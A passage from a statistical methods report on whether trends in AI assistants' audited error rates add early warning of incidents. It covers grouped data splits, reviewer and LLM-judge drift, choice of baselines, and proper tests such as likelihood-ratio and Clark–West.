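Although each extra row has its own features, the rows are not independent, because successive eight-week windows share seven of their eight readings. Even if an assistant's true error rate never changed, its slopes in consecutive weeks would have a correlation of 0.63. So one unlucky run of audits produces several high slopes in a row, and if an incident happens to follow, up to four positive rows seem to support the trend. If those four rows carried the same information, an analysis that treated them as independent would report a standard error half as large as it should be. Confidence intervals therefore have to be calculated by resampling whole groups instead of individual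 rows.

Overlap does more damage when an analyst splits the rows at random into training and test sets, because near-copies of the test rows then appear in the training set. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured this with sensor data in which neighbouring windows overlapped by up to 99.86%. When the spacing between windows grew from 2 steps to 100, precision under a random split fell by a median of 0.256 across 14 matched pairs of runs. Some of that drop may come from having fewer training windows. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists overlapping windows as a source of leakage from the future, and notes that one symptom of leakage is a collapse in performance when the analyst splits the data by date.

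The remedy is to keep related rows on the same side of the split. *Sparse Incident-Cluster Learning for 12-hour Port Flood Pre-warning in Digital-Twin Analytics* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that carries over well to AI incidents. The task was to predict whether an official flood warning for the port of Liverpool would start within 12 hours. Each row summarised eight water levels taken 15 minutes apart, using features such as the slope and the difference between the later and earlier halves. Of the 2,067 rows, 393 were positive, but these came from only four clusters of warnings between September and November 2025.

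The protocol has four stages:

1. Assign every positive row to the cluster of the warning that made it positive.
2. Hold out one whole cluster for testing. Use a second to tune the model and choose the alarm threshold, and train on the rest.
3. Select features again in each round, without using the test rows.
4. Repeat until each cluster has served once as the test.

Feature selection belongs inside the cross-validation loop, using only the three training clusters, because features chosen using all four would carry information about the test cluster. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks rare positives ahead of negatives, ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 depending on the cluster held out. A random split of the 393 rows would have hidden most of that variation.

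Tuning and test data are hard to separate cleanly. Zhang and colleagues checked the dates and found that the two sets shared a day in three of the study's four rounds. In some rounds, the model could also learn from floods that came after the one it was tested on, so the results don't show how it would have performed in real time.

The simplest way to group the data from the 24 assistants is by system, holding out four assistants at a time and fitting the model on the other 20. Each incident then stays with its assistant. If one update to a shared model causes incidents in three assistants, those three assistants belong in the same group.

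It is not always obvious what counts as a group. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a study of models that predict how soon programmers will delete a line, reports a concordance (a version of the AUC for the timing of events) of 0.83 when the split keeps only the lines of one file together. The concordance fell to 0.75 when lines added in the same change stayed together, and to 0.72 on later data. Lines added in the same change tend to be deleted together, and assistants launched together on one model may well fail together.

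Whether to hold out whole systems for testing depends on how the operator will use the model. Hendel compared leaving missing hospital measurements blank with carrying the last value forward. When hours from the same patients appeared in both training and test data, carrying values forward seemed to improve the AUC by 0.163. When the test patients were new, the gain was 0.046. The repeated values had made individual patients easy to recognise, which inflated the first figure. He found no such inflation when training used only a patient's earlier hours, with outcomes already settled.

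An operator that will apply the model to new assistants should therefore test it on assistants left out of training. If the operator will apply it to the same 24 assistants, a split by date is fair, provided the training labels are complete by the time testing starts. If testing starts with predictions made at the end of week 28, the last usable training rows come from week 24, since their labels depend on weeks 25 to 28. Neither split replaces the other. In Hendel's data on hard-drive failures, for example, 95% of the drives had records on both sides of a cut by date.

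### How a new reviewer hid an improvement

Correct labels and careful splits don't help if this month's readings aren't comparable with last month's. The interviewing agent, which conducts tens of thousands of interviews a week for the recruitment firm micro1, shows how large this problem can be. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored recordings against a nine-part checklist that included delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores to get the quality index.

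Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. From then on, reviewer B scored about half of each batch. Within the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. A recording's reviewer was a much better predictor of its score than the fortnight it came from.

A batch's average is the agent's quality plus each reviewer's severity offset, weighted by the share of recordings that reviewer scored. When a reviewer with an offset of −0.79 takes over half the work, the average falls by about 0.4 even if the agent stays the same. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because the change of reviewers lowered it by 0.34. Over the whole period, the raw trend was close to zero, at 0.002 standard deviations per month, while the adjusted trend was 0.102.

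The adjustment is a regression with a separate term for each batch and each reviewer. It estimates the gap between A and B only from batches in which both scored the same agent. It assumes that this gap is constant, which was not quite true. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine shared batches, more than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito therefore also computed the trend from A's scores alone, which needs no adjustment, and found a rise of 0.124 per month. This is strong evidence that the regression did not create the improvement, but it does not rule out that A became more lenient over time.

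B scored delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did and conversation structure only 0.13 lower, but flagged critical failures less often, in 2.0% of recordings against 5.0% for A. The same change of staff therefore hid an improvement in the index and exaggerated one in critical failures, whose rate fell by 1.16 percentage points per month in the raw data and 0.78 after adjustment. A single correction for strictness would have left at least one of the two trends wrong.

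The largest step in the adjusted index, a rise of 0.34 in late May, matched no logged release and came seven weeks after the previous deployment. An unrecorded configuration change could explain it, or an update that the supplier made to the model without changing its name. The candidates may also have changed. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August. The recordings included no information about the candidates, so nobody could adjust for this.

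Zhang and Esposito also used the local-level model to estimate how long an evaluation stays useful. Without a new batch or a release, uncertainty about the agent's quality grows to the size of its largest observed release effect, 0.20 standard deviations, after about five weeks. This estimate is rough, with an interval of 1 to 21 weeks, but it is still a reason not to treat an old reading as the current level indefinitely.

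### Changes in users, sampling and automated judges

Complaint counts need to be divided by usage. The interviewing agent's volume roughly doubled between May and September. Tickets about interviews rose by 3.7% per month, a change within the range of chance, while tickets per interview fell by about 7% per month. Growth in use might have triggered an alarm based on the raw count, even without a decline in quality.

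A change in how the operator picks outputs for review can have a similar effect. Suppose reviewers used to draw all 400 outputs at random but now take 100 of them from conversations that users complained about. If the error rate is 15% in those 100 and 5% in the other 300, the audited rate rises from 5% to 7.5% even though the assistant is no worse.

Language models that grade outputs can change more suddenly than human graders, because a new version or a revised prompt can shift every score at once. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced one Gemini judge with a newer version and found that average scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the original judge a stricter prompt lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.23.

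When one judge grades all 24 assistants, a new version of the judge shifts all their scores in the same week. Subtracting the fleet's average change would remove that shift, but also any real decline caused by a shared model. Li distinguishes the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-graded outputs that the current judge repeatedly re-scores. Changes to the assistants cannot affect these outputs, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. The set has to be large enough. Li's method detected the new Gemini version in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset with 200 anchors and frequent re-scoring, but in only four with 50 anchors and less frequent re-scoring.

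Subtracting a constant does not always repair the series. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three judges on the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, which an operator could largely correct for. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, and no correction can recover the lost differences between them. A new judge may also rank outputs in a different order, giving different scores to two outputs that the old judge scored equally. In that case, the operator has to re-score stored outputs from every week in the window with the new judge, or leave the trend blank until the window contains only the new judge's scores.

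## Choosing the baseline that the trend must beat

The operator can use the table of system-weeks to measure how much a trend feature improves on a baseline model. That gain depends as much on the baseline as on the trend. The same rise in error rate can look very useful if the baseline uses a single noisy reading, but useless once the baseline uses a good estimate of the current rate.

Comparisons with weak baselines are common enough to have a name. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, a guide for medical researchers, calls the problem "weak comparator" bias and asks for comparisons with uninformed guessing and with the method already in use. For a trend feature, the candidates run from very weak to fairly strong:

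| Baseline model | What a gain from adding the trend would show |
|---|---|
| No predictor (every system-week gets the same risk) | Incidents tend to follow rising error rates, perhaps only because those rates are also high |
| Latest reading | Earlier readings help in some way, which may only be by averaging out noise |
| Latest reading on a suitable scale, such as its logarithm | The same, but a curved relation between error rate and risk no longer explains the gain |
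| Smoothed level on that scale | The direction of movement probably matters, since the baseline already averages out noise |
| Smoothed level and the system's own long-run average | Recent movement matters beyond how far the system is from its usual rate |
| The same, plus calendar time, age since release and measurement counts | The trend is more than a substitute for the passage of time or for how closely staff were watching |

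### The persistence forecast and the skill score

For forecasting the metric itself, the usual baseline is the persistence forecast, which predicts that the metric will stay at its last observed value. This baseline is hard to beat when a series drifts unpredictably. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) makes this point about stock indices. A neural network's error in index points doesn't show whether the network has learned anything useful unless it is compared with the persistence forecast's error on the same test data.

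The skill score turns that comparison into one number:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as good as the baseline has a skill of 0, and one worse than the baseline has negative skill. Suppose an assistant's first four weekly readings are 4%, 6%, 5% and 6%. The table shows three ways to forecast the third and fourth readings from the earlier ones.

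| Forecast | Week 3 (actual 5%) | Week 4 (actual 6%) | Average error (points) | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6% | 5% | 1.0 | 0 |
| The latest change continues | 8% | 4% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Average of all readings so far | 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a much larger comparison of this kind. They tested 19 open language models on questions sorted by date, and forecast each model's score on the next month's or next year's questions from its earlier scores. Their errors convert into these skill scores:

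| Trend forecast | Against the average of all past scores | Against persistence | Against a smoothed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, straight line | 29% | 12% | −11% |
| Monthly, damped trend | 36% | 20% | −1% |
| Yearly, straight line | 11% | −38% | −32% |
| Yearly, damped trend | 23% | −18% | −13% |

The monthly damped trend is 36% better, 20% better or slightly worse, depending on the baseline it is compared with. The smoothed level here is simple exponential smoothing, which has no slope. Persistence beats both trend forecasts on the yearly scores, which average over more questions and are presumably less noisy. Only the questions changed in this study, not the models, so it does not show how well trends would work on a deployed system that is degrading.

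For incidents, the error is usually the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Its average over all rows is the Brier score. If 8% of system-weeks are positive, a constant prediction of 8% scores 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. A model that scores 0.070 has a skill of only 5%, which is not unusual for rare events. To judge a trend, the operator should replace the constant prediction's score in the denominator with the level-only model's score.

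### How a weak baseline creates a gain

Suppose that the true error rates of the 24 assistants never change, but differ between assistants with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The latest audit of 400 outputs accounts for 46% of the variation in true rates. Adding the four-week slope raises this to 60% even though there is no trend, because the slope includes three earlier audits that help cancel the noise in the latest one. The average of the last four audits accounts for 77% on its own, and adding the slope to it gives no improvement.

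When the latest reading is also a predictor, the slope's coefficient is negative, as it was for a one-week change in a wandering rate. A table of AUCs would show the gain but not the sign. A similar effect probably explains much of the damped trend's 20% gain over persistence in the monthly scores, because plain smoothing did just as well.

A badly scaled level also makes the trend appear to improve prediction, but for a different reason. In this invented example, the odds of an incident are exactly proportional to the current error rate, so the recent rise does not affect them.

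| Error rate now | Rise over four weeks (points) | Odds of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6% | 2 | 0.04 |
| 12% | 3 | 0.08 |

A logistic model that uses the raw error rate cannot fit these three rows. In that model, each extra percentage point multiplies the odds by the same factor, but here the odds double from 3% to 6% and double again from 6% to 12%. If the analyst adds the recent rise, the model fits perfectly. Each point of error rate then multiplies the odds by 1.08 and each point of rise by 1.26, so the trend appears to matter a great deal. If the analyst instead uses the logarithm of the error rate, the model fits just as well without the rise.

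This happened in the reinforcement-learning experiment by Bu and colleagues, where the slope improved the AUC over the raw level but not over its logarithm. The operator should therefore compare a few scales for the level, or add a squared term, before including any trend feature.

### Differences between systems and changes within one

Assistants in the same fleet do different jobs, and some are always riskier than others. A model can reach a high AUC by ranking the assistants correctly, even if its scores do not separate any one assistant's dangerous weeks from its safe ones.

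Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured how large this effect can be. They studied models that use the early part of an AI agent's run to predict whether the run will fail, on tasks that agents attempted repeatedly. In one example, an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving the easier task nine times and the harder one once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easier task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the harder task 0.9. Its AUC over the 20 runs is 0.90, although it uses no data from the runs. Within either task, its AUC is 0.5 because all ten runs have the same score.

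The AUC compares pairs of cases, so it splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUC} = w \times \text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - w) \times \text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which the failed run and the successful run come from the same model attempting the same task. It is 18 out of 100 in the small example. In the study's main datasets, over 99.93% of pairs compared runs from different tasks or models, so performance within a task had almost no effect on the overall AUC. An oracle that scored each run by how often the same model failed the same task reached an overall AUC of 0.945, but only 0.5 within a task. Monitors using data from early in the run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. On one set of runs, the AUC within a task rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

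Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in language models' reasoning on math problems. A probe of a model's internal state after four tokens predicted whether the answer would be correct with an overall AUC of 0.849, but the AUC fell to 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

In the fleet of 24 assistants, a between-system comparison pairs a week before an incident in one assistant with a safe week in another. A within-system comparison takes both weeks from the same assistant. If all assistants contribute about the same number of safe weeks, only one pair in 24, or about 4%, is within-system. A trend that raised the within-system AUC from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing the between-system AUC would raise the overall AUC by only 0.008. A model that only identifies risky assistants can therefore look like an early-warning system if it is judged by overall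 AUC, while a trend that does give warning can look useless. The operator should report the between-system and within-system AUCs separately.

The two parts also support different decisions. An operator who knows which assistants are risky can audit them more often, but needs within-system information to decide when to step in. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget and found that choosing tasks by difficulty solved more tasks than stopping runs flagged by a monitor. On one dataset, stopping runs early began to help only when the monitor's AUC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

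The simplest way to remove stable differences between systems is to put each system's own average in the baseline. In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) compared this kind of baseline with models that predict people's stress and happiness from phone location data. The best model trained on each student's own data was wrong about whether a day was stressful 29.1% of the time, compared with 29.2% for always guessing that student's usual state. They found no significant gain over the personal baseline in any of their six comparisons, yet about 77% of the studies they reviewed had not reported such a baseline. They computed each person's usual state from the whole study, including later days, whereas an operator has only the data collected so far.

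The baseline needs both the system's current level and its own average, because either can be the better predictor. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compared simple baselines on seven sets of health data from phone apps. The user's last value was the best predictor in four and the user's own average in three. A model with both already captures one slow kind of change, the system's distance from its usual rate. A trend feature is then useful only if the recent path improves the prediction further.

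Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also measured how much less a new feature adds when the baseline already includes this kind of history. On one dataset, data from the current run gave an AUC of 0.726, which is 0.226 better than guessing. The record of the same model's other attempts at the same task gave 0.894 on its own, and adding the run data raised this by only 0.029, to 0.923.

### Time, attention and group averages

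When the outcome is an incident, within-system comparisons can make a metric look predictive just because it rises over time. An assistant leaves the data table when the incident begins, so its positive weeks are always the last ones before the incident and its safe weeks come earlier (unless it returns after a repair). The number of weeks since launch is therefore higher in every positive week than in any earlier safe week, which gives a within-system AUC of 1 even if age has no effect on risk. Any metric that drifts upwards for harmless reasons also gets an inflated AUC. One solution is to compare assistants at the same age, using how far each one's metric is from its own earlier average.

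Age can also be a real predictor, and so can the amount of attention that staff pay to a system. In Hendel's intensive-care data, hours since admission alone predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours with an AUC of 0.728 in new patients. Adding counts of how often staff had taken each measurement in the last six hours raised the AUC to 0.761. Adding the clinical values themselves then raised it by only 0.018.

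When Hendel left out the hour of stay, the clinical values and measurement counts together scored 0.681. A researcher who compared that score only with guessing would have concluded that the model predicted sepsis fairly well, although the hour alone scored higher.

The same could happen with AI systems. If error rates tend to rise in the first weeks after a release and incidents are also more common then, a slope may predict incidents only because it indicates a recent release. And if worried staff order extra reviews of an assistant, the number of reviews may be a better predictor than their results. The baseline should include such features where they vary, provided their values are known at the time of prediction. It can include the number of weeks since the last release, for example, but not a separate term for each calendar week, because nobody can estimate the term for a week that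 has not happened yet.

Averages over groups of similar cases can also be strong baselines. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tried to predict how much accuracy small classifiers would lose after an update to the language model they monitored. These classifiers read the model's internal activations to detect, for example, harmful requests. Duan built eight lookup tables that predicted the average loss for groups of cases, such as those with the same type of update or the same model layer. The best table's predictions had a rank correlation with the actual losses of 0.58 to 0.64, depending on which cases Duan held out. The learned predictors reached 0.67 to 0.72, a much smaller improvement over the best table than over a baseline of zero.

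Duan decided in advance that the learned predictors would succeed if they beat the best of the eight tables by at least 0.05 in at least two of four tests. They did so in three. The predictors used no trends, but setting the standard in advance would also suit tests of a trend feature, because an analyst who can choose the baseline afterwards can usually find one that the feature beats.

### Launch, rolling and seasonal reference periods

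A baseline model often contains a drift score or a distance from normal instead of a plain error rate. The choice of reference period can then change what the baseline measures.

Suppose an assistant's true error rate starts at 5% and climbs by 0.1 points each week, reaching 8.9% in week 40. The rate is then 3.55 points above the average of its first eight weeks, but only 0.45 points above the average of the previous eight weeks. This second gap has been the same since week nine, because the rolling average climbs along with the error rate. It is well below the sampling error of one audit, so an alarm based on it would probably miss the whole increase.

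The rolling gap is always 4.5 times the weekly climb, whatever the error rate is. So although the dashboard shows the gap as a level, it is a trend feature of the underlying error rate. The baseline also needs the plain error rate. If it contains only the gap, a slope over the same weeks will add little, and the operator may wrongly conclude that trends are useless.

A launch reference makes slow decline visible but goes out of date. Thomas and colleagues found an extreme case when they used past scores to choose the best model for sorting scientific papers by subject. When they used the average over all earlier years, they chose the same Llama model in each of 11 target years, although a Qwen model was better in ten of them. Later audits also don't average out noise in the launch reference. If a single launch audit was one point too low by chance, every later gap is one point too high. Averaging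 the first eight audits cuts the standard error of the reference from 1.09 points to 0.39.

Some metrics follow a cycle. For example, a homework assistant gets different questions during exams than in the holidays, so its error rate might rise every May. A seasonal reference compares each reading with the same point in an earlier cycle. On the industrial data in *IND-Eval* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, repeating the last value produced an average scaled error 22% larger than repeating the last season, even though the two forecasts were identical for several of the data sources. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the choice between such simple forecasts can strongly affect how good an advanced model looks. Forty weeks of daily readings are enough to estimate a weekly cycle, but not a yearly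 one.

For most fleets, a reasonable reference is the average of several early audits. The operator resets it only after a major release or a change of judge, and records every reset. The operator can also include a rolling reference as a trend feature.

### A minimum set of baselines

The operator should fix these five baselines before looking at how the trend performs:

1. A constant risk for every system-week.
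2. The rule already in use, such as the latest reading against a threshold.
3. A smoothed level on a suitable scale.
4. The smoothed level with the system's own average up to that week.
5. The smoothed level with age since release, and with the number of reviews if it varies.

The last two baselines are separate because 18 incidents are too few to fit a model with many coefficients. An operator whose fleet had hundreds of incidents could combine them. If the trend improves on only the first two baselines, the operator has a reason to smooth the level but not yet to add a trend to the alarm. To show that recent change adds early warning, the trend must improve on each of the other three by more than chance would produce, with the within-system and between-system AUCs reported separately.

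## Testing whether the trend adds anything

Once the baseline is fixed, the operator can fit two nested models to the same rows. One contains the smoothed level, and the other adds a slope, expressed here as the rise in percentage points over four weeks. The larger model can never fit those rows worse, because the two models are identical when the slope's coefficient is zero. A better fit is therefore evidence for the trend only if the improvement is larger than a useless feature would usually produce.

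### The likelihood-ratio test

The usual measure of fit for a logistic model is the deviance:

$$D = -2\sum_i \left[\,o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's predicted risk for row $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if an incident followed and 0 if not. When the predicted risk is 2%, an incident adds 7.8 to the deviance and a week without one adds 0.04. A lower total means a better fit.

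For this test, the operator labels a row positive only if an incident begins the next week, so each of the 18 incidents makes one row positive. With four-week labels, each incident would count up to four times, which alone could raise the statistic below from 3.1 to about 12 and bring its p-value under 0.001.

A constant risk of 18 in 960 gives a deviance of 178.8, ignoring the few weeks that the operator has to drop. Suppose the level brings this down to 168.0, and the level and slope together bring it down to 164.9. The likelihood-ratio statistic is the difference between the two models:

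$$G = 168.0 - 164.9 = 3.1$$

If the slope's true coefficient is zero, $G$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, for the one extra coefficient in the larger model. This distribution, which is that of a squared standard normal variable, has a mean of 1 and exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. A value of 3.1 or more occurs about 8% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.08.

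The Wald test, a related test, divides the fitted coefficient by its standard error. If the coefficient is 0.30 and its standard error is 0.17, the ratio is 1.76, which again gives a p-value of about 0.08. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from −0.03 to 0.63. With the level held fixed, a two-point rise could therefore multiply the odds of an incident by anything from 0.94 to 3.5, a range that includes both no effect and a large one.

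A coefficient of −0.30 would also give a $G$ of 3.1, but it would mean assistants whose error rate had just risen were at *lower* risk than others at the same level. This can happen when earlier readings mainly help to average out noise. An operator who declares in advance that only a positive coefficient will count can halve the p-value to 0.04 if the coefficient is positive. Choosing the direction after seeing the result would double the rate of false positives.

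The chi-squared distribution is an approximation, and it can be poor when there are few incidents and many predictors. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated a useless sixteenth predictor in data with 30 events and 60 non-events. The likelihood-ratio test was significant at the 5% level in 10.3% of simulations, compared with 5.5% when there were 480 of each. The approximation should be better with two predictors, but it is worth checking when there are only 18 incidents. The operator can simulate incidents from the level-only model's predicted risks, refit both models and record $G$, then repeat this a few thousand times. The share of $G$ values that are at least 3.1 is a p-value that does not depend on the approximation.

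### Why DeLong's test misses real improvements

Many analysts also test whether the AUC has gone up, usually with DeLong's test. The test divides the difference between the two AUCs by its standard error, estimated from how the scores vary among the positive and negative rows, and compares the result with a normal distribution. This comparison is wrong for nested models fitted and tested on the same data, as Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) explain in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*.

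If the slope is useless, the level alone gives the best possible ranking, so any weight on the slope can only lower the true AUC. Close to that maximum, a small error in the slope's coefficient changes the AUC in proportion to the square of the error, and squared errors do not follow a normal distribution. Heller, Seshan and colleagues show in *Inference for the difference in the area under the ROC curve* that the AUC difference is approximately normal only if a new feature is associated with the outcome. Otherwise, it follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions.

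DeLong's test then rarely gives a significant result. In *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012) simulated data with 100 cases and 900 non-cases, and a baseline with an AUC of 0.7. The table gives the share of simulations in which each test was significant at the 5% level.

| Test | Useless feature | Useful feature |
|---|---|---|
| Wald test of the coefficient | 5.1% | 90.8% |
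| DeLong's test | 0.2% | 28.0% |
| Bootstrap of the AUC gain, refitting both models each time | 1.4% | 66.6% |

A strong baseline makes DeLong's test for a difference in AUC even less likely to detect a useful feature. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) reports simulations in which the likelihood-ratio test detected one useful feature about 91% of the time, however well the baseline predicted. DeLong's test detected it 58% of the time with a useless baseline and only 36% of the time with the best one. The paper also describes a prostate cancer study in which body mass index had a p-value of 0.001 in the regression, but the rise in AUC from 0.718 to 0.725 had a p-value of 0.6.

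These conflicting results come from testing one hypothesis twice. At any given level, the baseline predicts the average risk across trends. If the trend matters, adding it spreads the predicted risks around that average, which improves the AUC and the Brier score. Otherwise, neither measure changes. The hypothesis that the trend's coefficient is zero is therefore the same as the hypothesis that the gain in AUC is zero. Pepe and colleagues prove that ten ways of stating that a feature adds nothing are equivalent. Like Vickers and colleagues, they conclude that one test of the coefficient is enough.

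The proof concerns true risks, so it applies to the fitted models only if they have roughly the right shape. When the baseline uses the wrong scale for the level, the trend can have a significant coefficient just because it corrects the curve. Pepe and colleagues therefore want analysts to check calibration first. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the rows with a predicted risk of 10% turn out positive. If the shape is still in doubt, they see a case for fitting the models on one set of data and testing the gain in performance on another.

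DeLong's test works in that second setting. Chen and colleagues, who wrote partly to defend the test, point out that its inventors designed it for two fixed models and fresh test data. In their simulations of that case, its false-positive rate was close to 5%. But it then tests a different hypothesis, that these two fitted models, with whatever errors their coefficients contain, rank new cases equally well. A trend can be informative and still fail this test because 18 incidents were too few to estimate its coefficient well. An operator who wants to know whether trends matter should test the coefficient, but one about to install a particular model also needs to know how that model performs on new data.

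### Measuring the size of the gain

Statistical significance does not measure usefulness. With enough incidents, even a tiny effect becomes significant. Even a fairly large effect on the odds may improve predictions only slightly. Suppose half the assistants in a fleet are like the steady one at a 6% error rate, with a 7% risk of an incident, and half are like the rising one at the same error rate, with a 12% risk. The level-only model gives every assistant a risk of 9.5%.

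| Measure | Level only | Level and trend |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.573 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.3140 | 0.3103 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.08598 | 0.08535 |

Log loss is half the deviance per row. The trend multiplies the odds by 1.8 here, yet the Brier score improves by less than 1%. The AUC improves more because it depends only on ranking, and the baseline could not rank these assistants at all. The gain in AUC would usually be smaller in a fleet where the assistants' levels differ.

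These figures also assume that the operator knows the true risks. A fitted model does worse on new data than on the data used to fit it. On average, a useless coefficient lowers the deviance by about 1 on the fitting data and raises it by about 1 on new data of the same size. The improvement of 3.1 in the running example therefore suggests an improvement of only about 1.1 on new data. The Akaike information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, uses the same subtraction of 2 per coefficient. Measuring the improvement directly on assistants or weeks left out of the fitting is better, and the operator should report the gain in AUC, log loss and Brier score on those data.

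Log loss and the Brier score are proper measures, meaning the correct probabilities get the best expected score. Classification accuracy, the share of rows a model puts in the right class, is usually not proper. A model that never predicts an incident is right in 98% of the system-weeks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 measures, recommends four things as essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks for each outcome, and a measure of practical value such as net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones.

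Operators often find a gain easier to interpret as a change in alarms than as a change in AUC. Pepe and colleagues added a blood measurement to a model that selects patients for an invasive test of the kidney arteries, and the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.82. With the threshold set to catch 80% of patients with the disease, the share of healthy patients sent for the test fell from 44% to 31%, although the confidence interval for that fall included zero. The equivalent measure for AI monitoring is the number of false alarms when the threshold is set to catch a fixed share of incidents.

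Demler and colleagues recommend testing the coefficient before giving an interval for the change in AUC. The interval can be informative even if the test is not significant. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*, a study of blood counts as signs of cancer of the womb lining, found that none of the indices was significant but still reported intervals to show how large a gain the data could not rule out. Such intervals are best treated as approximate, because Demler and colleagues did not check how often they contain the true gain when that gain is zero.

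### Reclassification can improve when predictions get worse

Medical researchers who found the AUC too insensitive turned to net reclassification improvement, or NRI. This measure counts how often the new model moves a prediction in the right direction. Its simplest version is

$$\text{NRI} = 2\,\left[P(\text{risk goes up} \mid \text{incident}) - P(\text{risk goes up} \mid \text{no incident})\right]$$

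Another version counts only moves between risk categories, such as from "low" to "high". Both sound reasonable, but neither is a proper measure.

The NRI can favour a worse model, as the 700 system-weeks from the start of this report show. The risk of an onset was 10% after a week with a high error rate and 2% after a week with a low one, so a baseline that predicts those two figures is exactly right. Suppose a new model uses the same information but wrongly predicts 15% and 1%. Of the 30 weeks followed by an onset, 20 had a high error rate, so the predicted risk goes up for 67% of them. It goes up for only 180 of the other 670 weeks, or 27%. The NRI is about 0.80, which looks like a large improvement, but the AUC is unchanged and the Brier score worsens from 0.0397 to 0.0405. *Net Reclassification Index* (2015), a blog post on the measure's odd behaviour, describes this kind of example.

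Adding a useless feature to a logistic regression can have a similar effect without anyone distorting the predictions on purpose. The feature gets a small coefficient by chance, which moves the log-odds up or down about equally often. But a probability cannot fall below zero, so among low-risk rows a few large rises balance many small falls, and more than half of the predictions go down. This imbalance is weaker at higher risks. Rows that precede incidents tend to start with higher risks, so a larger share of their predictions go up, and the NRI is positive.

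Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, added four markers with no predictive ability to a risk model, fitted it on 420 people and tested it on 420 or 840 others. The net reclassification index (NRI) was significant in 63.0% of the training sets and in 18.8% to 34.4% of the test sets, compared with about 5% for the likelihood-ratio test. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, write that large test sets do not solve the problem. They add that poorly fitting models cannot produce large gains in the AUC, net benefit or Brier score in this way.

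The integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) often appears beside the NRI. It is the change in the gap between the average predicted risk for rows with an incident and the average for rows without one. In the 700 system-weeks, the distorted predictions widen that gap from 3.2 to 5.6 percentage points, so the IDI is positive too. An operator can safely leave out both measures.

### Forecasting next month's error rate

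When the outcome is a number, such as the audited error rate four weeks from now, every system-week provides information, not just the 18 that precede incidents. Two forecasts, $\hat y_1$ from the level alone and $\hat y_2$ from the level and slope, can be compared by their squared errors. The Diebold–Mariano test averages the difference $(y-\hat y_1)^2 - (y-\hat y_2)^2$ over all pairs of forecasts and divides that average by its standard error. The test works well for forecasts from two unrelated sources.

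With nested models it runs into the same trouble as DeLong's test. If the slope is useless, the two forecasts converge as the data grow, and both the average difference and its standard error shrink towards zero. In a limited sample, the larger model is also at a disadvantage, because its chance coefficient on the slope adds noise. Writing $e_1 = y - \hat y_1$, the difference in squared errors is

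$$-2e_1(\hat y_1-\hat y_2) - (\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2$$

The first term averages about zero when the slope is useless, but the second can never be positive. A test that expects an average of zero is therefore biased against the trend. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct this by adding the second term back:

$$a = (y-\hat y_1)^2 - \left[(y-\hat y_2)^2 - (\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2\right]$$

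The operator averages $a$ over all forecasts and divides the average by its standard error. The test is one-sided, so a ratio above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. Three invented forecasts show what the correction does.

| Level only | Level and slope | Actual | Difference in squared errors | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7% | 6.6% | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 4% | 4.7% | −0.40 | 0.60 |
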